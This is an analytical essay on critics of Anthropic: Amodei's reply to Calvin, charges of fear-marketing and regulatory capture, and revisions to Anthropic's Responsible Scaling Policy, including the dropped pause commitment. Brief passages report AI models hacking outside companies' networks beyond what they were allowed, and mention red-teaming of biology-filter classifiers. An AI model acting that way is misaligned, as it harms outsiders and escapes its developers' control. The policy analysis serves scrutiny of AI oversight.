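Amodei had answered many of these accusations in public a month earlier. In October someone leaked a draft AI bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices, and Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, defended it while admitting that it could be better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought Cimino had missed the central problem. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who investigates frontier companies, asked in effect what sort of company Anthropic was, and listed nine things it had done in the past year. Amodei replied at length. Mowshowitz sets out both sides, and they compare as follows:

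| What Calvin listed | How Amodei answered |
|---|---|
| An in-house team to design custom chips | Ordinary business |
| Computing deals worth $500 billion | Ordinary business |
| Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks | Ordinary business |
| Massive use of the company's own computing to speed up AI research | Ordinary business |
| The new Responsible Scaling Policy, without its unilateral commitments to slow or stop | Defended as necessary for flexibility |
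| A weaker "frontier compliance framework" beside it, with nothing binding on models used inside the company | Defended as necessary for flexibility |
| A letter to Congress, later walked back, that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders | Could have gone better |
| The comment that "you can't do safety from second place" | Could have gone better |
| The draft bill, which would override parts of state law and make it hard for the federal government to block a model | Could have gone better |

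Amodei then offered nine choices of his own from the same year, which he said had strong safety benefits and cost the company a great deal commercially. Anthropic had:

- supported SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, when doing so was politically dangerous
- put very strict biology filters on its models
- delayed the release of Claude Mythos
- published the June policy essay
- clashed with the US Department of War
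- supported export controls on chips
- refused to sell to companies based in China
- published extensive reports on its models
- given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund

In his view this list far outweighs Calvin's.

His answer that the first four items are ordinary is correct but does not address the complaint. Every frontier company wants chips, computing and AI that speeds up its research, and Calvin's objection is that Anthropic behaves like every frontier company. Amodei says that a good part of what Calvin criticises follows from the race to the top. Someone who accepts that strategy will see the four items as an unwelcome consequence of it, but calling them ordinary won't persuade someone who rejects it, because the items are what that person objects to.

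Amodei adds that the four items came before his September call for a slower pace. This clears him of saying one thing and doing another in the same month, but the computing contracts still bind the company, and it needs revenue to pay for them. Some evidence that the work in question has slowed since September provides a better defence. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next model and moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

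Amodei takes responsibility for the three items he regrets, though Mowshowitz reads him as adding that the right number of mistakes is not zero. That is fair for a company making many decisions quickly, but it is awkward that all three mistakes favored the company. The letter played down an incident, the comment justified staying in the lead, and the bill would have protected developers from having their models blocked. Random errors would sometimes hurt the company instead. However, Calvin chose the examples, and a critic has no reason to list the occasions when Anthropic was too hard on itself.

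Flexibility is the least satisfying of the three answers. A company has good reason to avoid rigid rules if it doesn't yet know which dangers will matter, but it would also ask for flexibility if it expected to find the rules inconvenient. Outsiders can therefore learn very little from the request.

Mowshowitz was delighted that Amodei had replied directly and in detail. He agreed that the nine choices were expensive and did not think any of them was a scheme. In his view, other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases, sometimes in ways the public could not see. He thinks the company may well be the best of those available and still not good enough for the situation.

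### What a sacrifice can prove

Amodei's reply relies on what economists call a costly signal, an action that reveals sincere motives because an insincere actor would not accept the loss it brings. The loss has to outweigh any benefits. Support for export controls may annoy powerful people, but it also hampers Chinese competitors. Detailed safety reports take work, but they also reassure customers and attract researchers who might otherwise go elsewhere. Refusing Chinese customers gives up sales directly, and a quarrel with a government department is a risky way to seek publicity. Amodei noted that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each choice. They would need a different one nearly every time, though, while concern for safety would explain most of the choices.

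Former employees who now criticise Anthropic, and so have little reason to flatter it, still describe people there as sincere. Coxon wrote that the fear of AI among the people building it "is not a marketing stunt". Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, says that Amodei is driven by immense care for the world. Zarkesh led an internal research infrastructure team and quit partly over doubts that the world was better off with the company in it.

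Knowing that a lab is sincere does not tell an observer whether it is reckless. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer considers three views of a lab equally likely, then sees it make an expensive sacrifice that a sincere lab is four times as likely to make as an insincere one.

| View of the lab | Before | Chance that such a lab makes the sacrifice | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| It only pretends to care | 33% | 10% | 11% |
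| It cares, but is reckless to compete | 33% | 40% | 44% |
| It cares, and is right to compete | 33% | 40% | 44% |

The observer should think better of the lab, since the chance that it is right to compete has risen from 33% to 44%, but the chance that it is sincerely reckless has risen by the same amount. Further sacrifices of this kind could almost eliminate the suspicion that the lab is pretending, but the observer would still consider the other two views equally likely.

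Telling them apart requires an action that a reckless lab, even a sincere one, would be less willing to take, most obviously giving up speed or position in the race. None of Amodei's nine choices clearly does that. The Mythos delay comes closest, but holding back a finished model does not stop its developer from using it or training the next one. The postponed training run is stronger evidence because it slows Anthropic somewhat. But it came after Amodei's reply and months of criticism, so it is better evidence of what Anthropic will do under pressure than of how it behaved before.

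Amodei could fairly object that the nine choices do more than show good motives. Biology filters, for example, may prevent an attack, and a lower total risk is relevant to whether the company is reckless. But by that standard, what the choices cost Anthropic doesn't matter, since a free measure that prevented an attack would count for more than an expensive one that did nothing. Comparing the lengths of two lists wouldn't settle the matter either, because a single decision that sped up the whole field could outweigh a dozen useful precautions.

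Zarkesh suggests that sincerity can even make recklessness more likely. People who are convinced that their company will handle AI better than its competitors have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and then a reason to compromise on safety when caution would let a competitor overtake it. By Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research. It then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see progress toward recursive self-improvement as desirable. Zarkesh was disturbed by how hard it was to justify any decision that risked falling behind. This reasoning also affects how a company sees its rivals, because the more charitably Anthropic judges OpenAI, the harder it becomes to explain why Anthropic must stay ahead.

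A company of the kind Zarkesh describes would give up revenue, anger officials and give away stock, and it would also sign the computing deals. Zarkesh is one person looking back on a job that ended unhappily, and acknowledges that a competitive position has real value and that the decisions were difficult. But Zarkesh's account explains the evidence on both lists better than the theory that Anthropic is faking.

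### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The MisAnthropic Statement acknowledges in its preamble that Anthropic's rivals are racing too. It singles out Anthropic because, it says, only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company and uses that reputation for commercial and political ends. This is a slight exaggeration, given what OpenAI still says about safe systems, but it is close to true in 2026. Unfortunately, a lab can escape this criticism by promising less, as OpenAI has already begun to do, without becoming any safer.

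The charge of recklessness applies to OpenAI at least as strongly. Coxon, who spent three years doing research at both companies, wrote that neither is acting responsibly. Soares addresses his first four steps to the leaders of AI companies in general, and OpenAI's founders justified entering the field with much the same excuse that Anthropic's founders later used. OpenAI once had an unusually direct answer to Soares in its Charter's assistance clause, but its current principles leave that clause out.

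OpenAI also made a sacrifice recently when it published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well each model predicts text. Frontier labs normally guard these figures closely because they reveal how fast a competitor is improving. Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch", since OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate, and thinks the figures could help the labs agree on a shared way to slow down. Zarkesh also points out that a limit based on perplexity might suit OpenAI's competitive position. The costly-signal test gives the same result as for Anthropic. The disclosure is some evidence that OpenAI wants an agreement, but OpenAI can publish the figures and still train at full speed.

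Google DeepMind is less open to the charge of hypocrisy because it relies less on a reputation for safety, but it is just as open to the charge of racing. Legg gave his warning in 2011, before either of the other companies existed, and DeepMind has competed at the frontier ever since. Its managers have a stronger case than Amodei for saying they don't control the pace, since their parent company would probably replace them if they stopped. But under the duty Soares describes, people who say they have no choice should publicly ask for one, and DeepMind's managers have the most reason to do so because their claim is the strongest.

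## Accelerationists, officials and rivals say the danger is overstated and the warnings serve the companies

When the heads of the labs do ask for limits, other critics find the request itself suspicious. Accelerationists, some officials in Washington and several rival executives think the companies gain by frightening people. Their case combines three claims:

- Advanced AI is much less dangerous than the labs say.
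- The warnings advertise how powerful the labs' products are.
- The warnings prepare the ground for rules that keep out competitors.

Any of these criticisms could be true without the others. A company can sincerely overestimate a danger, use a real one as marketing, or ask for a rule that prevents attacks and also protects its market share. Proof that the labs profit from their warnings would not settle how dangerous AI is.

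### The claim that the danger is small

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the accelerationist case in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run Mechanize, a start-up trying to automate as much work as possible, and critics tell them that this will destroy the world. They say they would like to answer but can find "no standard argument to respond to". Their title also calls such predictions unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against them. One reader objected that accepting only empirical evidence is arbitrary.

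The complaint has some merit. Samin, who fears AI far more than accelerationists do, makes it too, having asked what evidence would change Anthropic's mind about alignment and found no public answer. But researchers can test parts of the prediction, such as whether models deceive their developers or act without authorisation. The OpenAI model that broke into other companies' networks is evidence that a developer can fail to contain a system. It is much weaker evidence that such a failure could kill everyone, because that depends on how capable later systems become and whether safeguards improve with them.

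Yann LeCun's doubts are more technical. In October 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that talk of an existential threat was "complete B.S.", because language models lack lasting memory, real planning and an understanding of the physical world. Progress in mathematics and programming since then has made this argument harder to defend. It also applies only to language models, which are just one route to dangerous AI. LeCun himself is working on systems that would understand the physical world, and for those he argues instead that engineers can build in safe objectives.

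David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, told CBS News that the alarm of September 2026 was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026), Karpf, the critic of technology executives' manifestos, accepts that the people giving the warnings believe them, but sees no reason why anyone else should. He says almost everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalist community, a movement devoted to improving human reasoning. If he is right, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view separately.

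### Fear as advertising

In April 2026 Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that this was "clearly incredible marketing", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He compared it to telling people that you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them, then adding, "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". He also suggested that some people in the industry use safety as a reason to keep AI in the hands of a few.

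Altman's comparison could apply even if the danger is real. Someone who builds a real bomb and then sells shelters is exploiting a danger he created rather than lying about it. Alexander describes a version of the criticism that does involve exaggeration, in which a customer who hears that AI is clever enough to kill everyone may conclude that it must be clever enough for office work.

A warning can promote a company's product and still be accurate. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but that it alarmed cryptographers enough for them to set up an emergency review group. The disclosure made Claude look powerful, but it also gave outside experts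 something they could check, unlike a statement about the probability of extinction.

Altman's own statements now make him an awkward source for the theory. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Altman backed him within hours. On the day of the encryption disclosure, he and Greg Brockman warned that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Either he has come to share the fear or he is using the marketing he complained about. His April remark is still an informed opinion about how a competitor's caution looks to customers, but he had an obvious interest in making that caution look insincere.

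### Warnings as groundwork for regulation

Regulatory capture happens when a regulated company shapes the rules to serve itself and burden its rivals. Sacks, then the White House's "AI and crypto czar", made the accusation famous on 14 October 2025. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had published an essay that described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and urged companies to be open about what they were building. Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

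Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" because Anthropic agreed with the administration on many issues, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei answered a week later that Anthropic had supported California's main AI safety law only after it exempted all but the largest developers. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* considered this the more substantive part of a statement otherwise full of flattery for the president. It added that many critics of the industry would agree with Sacks that such warnings are self-serving, but would find the argument more compelling from someone other than Sacks or Musk, who had both influenced AI policy by working directly for the president.

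Sacks made a more specific objection in September 2026, asking why companies that want to slow down need the government's permission, as Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. They don't need it, but a company that slows down alone cannot slow its competitors, and Amodei answers that only a law can ensure that everyone complies. A factory owner can similarly favour a pollution limit without being the first to pay for filters, so the question is a weak objection to regulation, though it is a fair test of sincerity.

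When Amodei published his November plan for regulating frontier labs, Sacks called it obvious "regulatory capture". He argued, as quoted by VandeHei and Allen, that audits and similar duties are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while businesses that build many small custom models cannot. If compliance cost $50 million a year, for example, that would be about 0.3% of what Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026, but two and a half times the annual revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. An exemption for small developers would remove the start-up's cost entirely, however, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the plan as covering frontier companies. Sacks's point therefore depends on which developers Congress decides to cover. His worry has some basis, because safety advocates do want some rules for smaller models, especially those that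 anyone can download and alter.

Rivals have also criticized Amodei personally. In June 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at a conference in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. Huang said Amodei thinks AI is so frightening and so expensive that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei has called the claim that he wants to control the industry an outrageous lie. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, notes that the two men have disagreed all year about China and open source. Nvidia benefits from selling chips to many developers in many countries, and Amodei supports export controls that stop some of those sales.

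Advocates of open models have the most to lose from strict rules. Anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so its maker cannot withdraw it or control how people use it. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude, LeCun told an alarmed senator that he was being "played" by people who wanted to regulate open models out of existence. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The real AI doomsday scenario?* calls such warnings "doom trolling" and says Amodei would send open models to "software jail".

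In July 2026 dozens of technology companies, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a joint letter asking Washington not to restrict open-weight AI. Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign. Amodei said he had "never advocated" a ban, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The letter makes it difficult to accuse the large labs of a joint plot against open models, since two of the three safety-focused companies signed it, but it does not reduce the suspicion about Anthropic.

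### A company that needs an oligopoly

Doescher (2026) argues in the *Washington Examiner* article *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that the company has a business reason to want regulation. Unless Anthropic's revenue keeps accelerating, she argues, it cannot afford for AI to lose its "effective oligopoly", a market with only a few sellers.

Anthropic's finances help to explain why it might benefit from rules that restrict open models or discourage new developers. Scherer (2026), in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public*, points out that most of the company's roughly $900 billion in spending commitments stretch into the 2030s. Anthropic also has to recover the cost of developing its models, whereas a company that only hosts another developer's open-weight model can charge little more than its running costs. If such a model were nearly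 as good as Claude, Anthropic would have to cut its prices and might not recover its development costs. The rules would delay that competition.

This is a good account of what Anthropic might want, but it doesn't show that anyone acted on that incentive. The same debts also give Anthropic a reason to oppose rules that delay its next model, yet Amodei has asked for some such rules. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence software company Palantir, warned in September that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI favour could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*. His warning is more striking than most because he has invested in Anthropic and would presumably profit from an oligopoly.

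### Alexander's reply

In his October essay, Alexander calls the stories about hype, distraction and regulatory capture "clearly false" and gives three reasons.

Alexander begins with experts who have no company to promote. In 2024, Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Alexander says most were academics without company ties. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun. In 2023, Hinton left Google to speak about the danger, which he put at between 10% and 50%, and Bengio turned to campaigning. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost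 him $2 million in shares.

These people are strong evidence against the claim that executives made up the fear to sell something. They do not establish Alexander's further claim that company staff and outsiders are equally worried, because he picked the individuals and gives no separate survey figures for the two groups.

The survey also doesn't show that the risk is real. A researcher who answers 10% still thinks there is a 90% chance that it won't happen, and being good at building AI doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting its effects on civilisation. The exact proportion of worried researchers is also uncertain. In the same team's 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the team phrased the question. About 15% of the researchers invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more willing to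 answer. Still, many informed people with no shares at stake take the possibility seriously, so it is unreasonable to dismiss the danger as a sales pitch, though it is reasonable to think the danger is small.

Alexander also cites the dates of Amodei's statements. A 62-page record of a discussion on 27 October 2013 between Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and others documents Amodei's early concern. In 2017 Amodei told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he hoped competing AI organisations would cooperate on safety. His 2026 call for pacing asks for much the same thing, so he probably did not devise it for a stock market listing. But the dates are little help in explaining why the call was made in 2026, because a company can hold a belief for years and still choose when to publicise it.

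His last reason is that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb", and some evidence supports him. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that politicians in Washington have come to see AI leaders as a "monumental political liability". *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the government's ability to shut the company down as a difficulty for its share sale. Executives also seem to have doubted that gloomy warnings help sell shares. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) notes that both Amodei and Altman softened their warnings about job losses as their companies prepared to go public.

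But the warnings have not scared investors away. Anthropic raised its $81 billion after months of public alarm, and Nitzberg (2026), in *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations*, reported that the shares rose sharply on the day Amodei published his November plan. One day's trading cannot show that the plan caused the rise, but it is hard to call the warnings ruinous. The evidence is consistent with the warnings having hurt Anthropic politically, while any commercial harm has been small or uncertain.

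### Sincere beliefs and convenient rules

Alexander's first two reasons largely succeed in showing that the fear is genuine, but regulatory capture can happen even when everyone is sincere. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because the bans removed their competition. The investor Marc Andreessen applied the comparison to AI in a 2023 essay, casting some chief executives as bootleggers. At a safety-focused lab, the same person can be both Baptist and bootlegger. Someone who fears AI and also runs an AI company will tend to think of rules that resemble what the company already does, and those rules will cost the company less than they cost anyone else.

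The worry that warnings about AI serve the companies extends beyond opponents of regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no rules are necessary, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write them. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues, without alleging a plot, that fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that concentrate the industry and make it less transparent.

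The people who make this accusation have interests too. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups spread the story of a safety "psyop" because they want AI left unregulated, but concedes that well-funded groups also promote the warnings. Dismissing speakers for their financial motives would rule out almost everyone in this dispute, so it is more useful to ask what a proposed rule would do.

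The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that, according to people he trusted, Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic employee called this "completely false", according to Benzinga's *CEO Dario Amodei Pushes Back on Criticism From Critics*, and Baker replied that people believed it because it matched Amodei's public message. Amodei answered in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones. The laws it has discussed exempt small developers, the tests it wants are stricter for the strongest models, and its version of pacing would not restrict companies that are catching up. He thinks AI concentrates power mainly because better models need more computing, whatever the rules.

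These features count against the simple theory that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups. They count less against the theory that the leading labs would profit from slowing down together. Research computing is Anthropic's largest computing expense, and each leading lab has to keep spending because the others do. If they all slowed down, each could sell its current model for longer and give more of its chips to paying customers without falling behind the other leaders. This would be profitable as long as the labs behind them did not catch up too quickly.

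Amodei says he would let them catch up, which would reduce that profit. But he also supports government testing of open-weight models once they come close to the frontier. And he supports Demis Hassabis's proposal for an AI body like FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. If the leading labs paid for such a body and supplied its experts, they would have some influence over the tests their challengers had to pass. A challenger would face the strictest tests just as it became a serious competitor, though that is also when its model would become dangerous enough to need them.

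## Whether the labs' safety promises bind them

Until Congress passes a law of the kind Amodei wants, most limits on how an American lab handles a dangerous model are ones the lab wrote itself, in a safety framework that it publishes and can rewrite. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. The RSP got most of its force from a promise to pause if Anthropic's safeguards weren't ready, which Anthropic dropped in February 2026.

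### How a safety framework works

The original design has four steps:

1. Capability threshold: the lab describes an ability that would make a model dangerous. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to give people with an undergraduate science degree significant help in making a biological weapon.
2. Test: the lab checks whether a model has that ability.
3. Required safeguard: the lab lists the protections such a model needs, for example filters that block questions about weapons, or security that stops thieves from copying the model's weights.
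4. Pause: if the protections aren't ready, the lab stops training the model or holds back its release until they are.

Pausing is the expensive part of a safety promise. A lab whose security is behind schedule can delay its model or release it underprotected, and unless it has committed to pause, it remains free to release it underprotected.

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, because it didn't yet know what more capable models would need. In May 2025 it could no longer argue convincingly that its models posed little risk of helping amateurs make chemical or biological weapons, so it switched on ASL-3 as a precaution. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to build better classifiers, AI filters that screen what users ask and what the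 model answers. This is good evidence that a framework can change what a company does, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic would have paused if the safeguards hadn't been ready in time.

In version 2.2 of its policy, dated 14 May, Anthropic also narrowed the security standard, so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that a few employees capable of theft hardly changed it. This is plausible, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement just as it fell due, so it can't expect outsiders to take the explanation on trust.

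Something similar had happened in 2024. Anthropic's log of the policy's versions (2026) lists several early shortfalls: one round of tests was finished three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area had no proper safety margin. Anthropic judged that none of them had created much risk, and outsiders know about them because Anthropic published them. The company then extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

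### How the exception grew

In the first version of its safety policy, Anthropic promised to stop training larger models, or to hold back new ones, whenever its safeguards fell behind. The policy also allowed Anthropic an exception in response to dangerous rivals, which it widened a year later and made unnecessary in 2026.

| Version | If Anthropic's safeguards aren't ready | If a rival lacks safeguards |
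|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Don't train or release the model | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general duty to pause | Anthropic starts from a lower level and adds stronger safeguards if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead |

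The first exception covered a situation close to war, in which AI would help to stop the attacker. The second could apply to any careless competitor whose conduct posed a serious risk, and in an industry with several frontier developers there may always be one. To use it, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. But the clause was in a footnote, and as Williams and Freund point out, it made all of the policy's commitments conditional in principle.

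### What version 3.0 removed and added

The main commitment Anthropic dropped was the one to pause. It also dropped its unilateral promise to reach Security Level 4, a standard from the American research institute RAND that is meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic now includes that standard in its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It also no longer promises that, once a model can do the work of an entry-level researcher, it will make an "affirmative case", a written argument that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic kept all the protections already in place, so the change affects only what it will do about stronger models.

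In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report assesses the overall danger from its models, including some used only internally, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify continuing. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. It promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if that safeguard is clearly better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost.

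A conditional duty to delay remains in an appendix and applies in two situations. In one, Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Neither is likely to arise, because frontier labs are secretive and have similar capabilities, and Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies. The duty doesn't cover the situation most people expect, in which several labs have similarly capable models and at least one of them is careless.

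Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, and not every change favoured the company. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In July it promised the fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with ordinary clearance, but it also promised to disclose every redaction in the public version. The July version, 3.4, was still in force when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

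Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough for the company to go ahead. If they rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic's model adds little to the danger from its rivals' models (its "marginal risk"), the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that one company cannot make the world safe by stopping. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do research on frontier models. In the policy, Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but describes it as likely enough to prepare for. In the announcement, it adds three difficulties that it met in practice.

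The test results turned out to be unclear. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available before such studies finished. The uncertainty is a problem for anyone who hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act. It is a weaker reason to abandon the pause, because a company can treat an unclear result as if it showed high risk, as Anthropic did in May 2025.

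Governments did not act as Anthropic had hoped. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". Williams and Freund reply that a company which thinks only regulation can solve the problem should campaign harder for it. Their criticism was fair in March, but Amodei has since answered part of it in his June and November essays.

The third difficulty is that no company can build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that RAND's highest standard, Security Level 5, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. That doesn't settle whether a company alone could meet Level 4, which Anthropic moved to its list of recommendations. Karnofsky, however, saw no way to withstand state-backed attackers in the time available except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting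 models so heavily that the effect would be much the same.

A critic could say that this is no flaw in the old policy, since Anthropic made the commitment for exactly the case in which a safeguard isn't ready. Karnofsky answers that Anthropic shouldn't slow down alone in today's conditions, because it would look alarmist and its competitors would take advantage. So the difficulty of building the safeguards adds little by itself to the case for dropping the commitment to pause, which depends on whether pausing alone would do any good.

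Karnofsky's remaining argument is that the old policy discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have meant very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. The people making that judgement worked for the company that would have had to add the safeguards or pause. Version 3.0 reduces the temptation by removing most of the consequences, which should make the reports more candid but also weakens the constraint on the company. Anthropic could instead have kept the consequences and let an outside body decide when a model had crossed the threshold.

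### What employees had told people

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it followed the proper procedure when it did. Critics accuse it of breaking a promise because of how its staff described the policy before the revision.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz collects accounts of how Anthropic employees described the policy. When a critic complained that it did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, as Ulysses was bound so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens. According to Habryka, some also said they were ready to pause if they could not secure their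 models against state-backed hackers.

Hubinger has since explained that he was describing where the lines were and never said that Anthropic wouldn't move them. His words can be read that way, though most people would not have done so. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, says the company misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by now, and argues that the new commitments "still have some heft". Habryka does not include Karnofsky in his complaint, because Karnofsky had always described the policy to him as something looser.

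Habryka's memories of private conversations are hard to check, but Hubinger's comments are in writing. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. The company benefited from that impression, because some people who feared AI thought the pause commitment made it acceptable to work there, or to stop objecting to those who did. They did not get the binding commitment they were told about, even if the published text never guaranteed one.

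Few of the critics wanted Anthropic to keep the old policy. Habryka calls it unworkable and thinks the company was right to abandon it, but wants the company held to account for having made the promise. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to act on it, but still considers the change a breach that will make later promises harder to believe, from Anthropic or anyone else. It is reasonable to hold Anthropic to account without wanting the old policy back. If a company could cancel a promise without consequence whenever it had a good argument, others would learn from the promise only what the company intended when it made it.

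### Why GovAI's analysts changed their minds

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0, mainly because without the pause commitment Anthropic is more likely to release a model that poses unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning that might have pushed others to act. A report that concludes the risk is too high and then justifies releasing the model anyway won't have the same effect.

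They became more positive after comparing Anthropic's options. It could keep the commitment, pause, and fall behind. It could keep the commitment but use the escape clause to avoid pausing, which would tempt it to understate its own contribution to the danger. Or it could openly drop the commitment and offer something else. They prefer the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. Their approval is therefore a judgement about honesty, and offers little comfort to anyone who had counted on the pause. They also worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without adopting the new reporting, and they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress. They would have liked it to promise minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals, or a board vote before releasing models above a certain level.

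The record since March mostly supports their view of the new measures. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one goal, building an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, on 6 October, almost three months before its target date. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Risk Reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) he admits he was wrong, because Anthropic was disclosing alarming things it could have kept to itself.

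One of those disclosures is awkward for the policy because it concerns the firmest promise left in it, which is to maintain the ASL-3 protections whatever rivals do. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company revealed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifier safeguards, which are part of those protections. Candour after the event is worth having, but for nearly a year the company didn't know that its protection was incomplete.

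### The threshold Anthropic says it has reached

In November 2026 Anthropic reached the situation that critics of version 3.0 of its policy had worried about. The policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at twice the normal rate and automation could plausibly account for much of the increase. At that rate, two years of progress would take one year, so if a normal year multiplied a model's effective scale by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by about 81.

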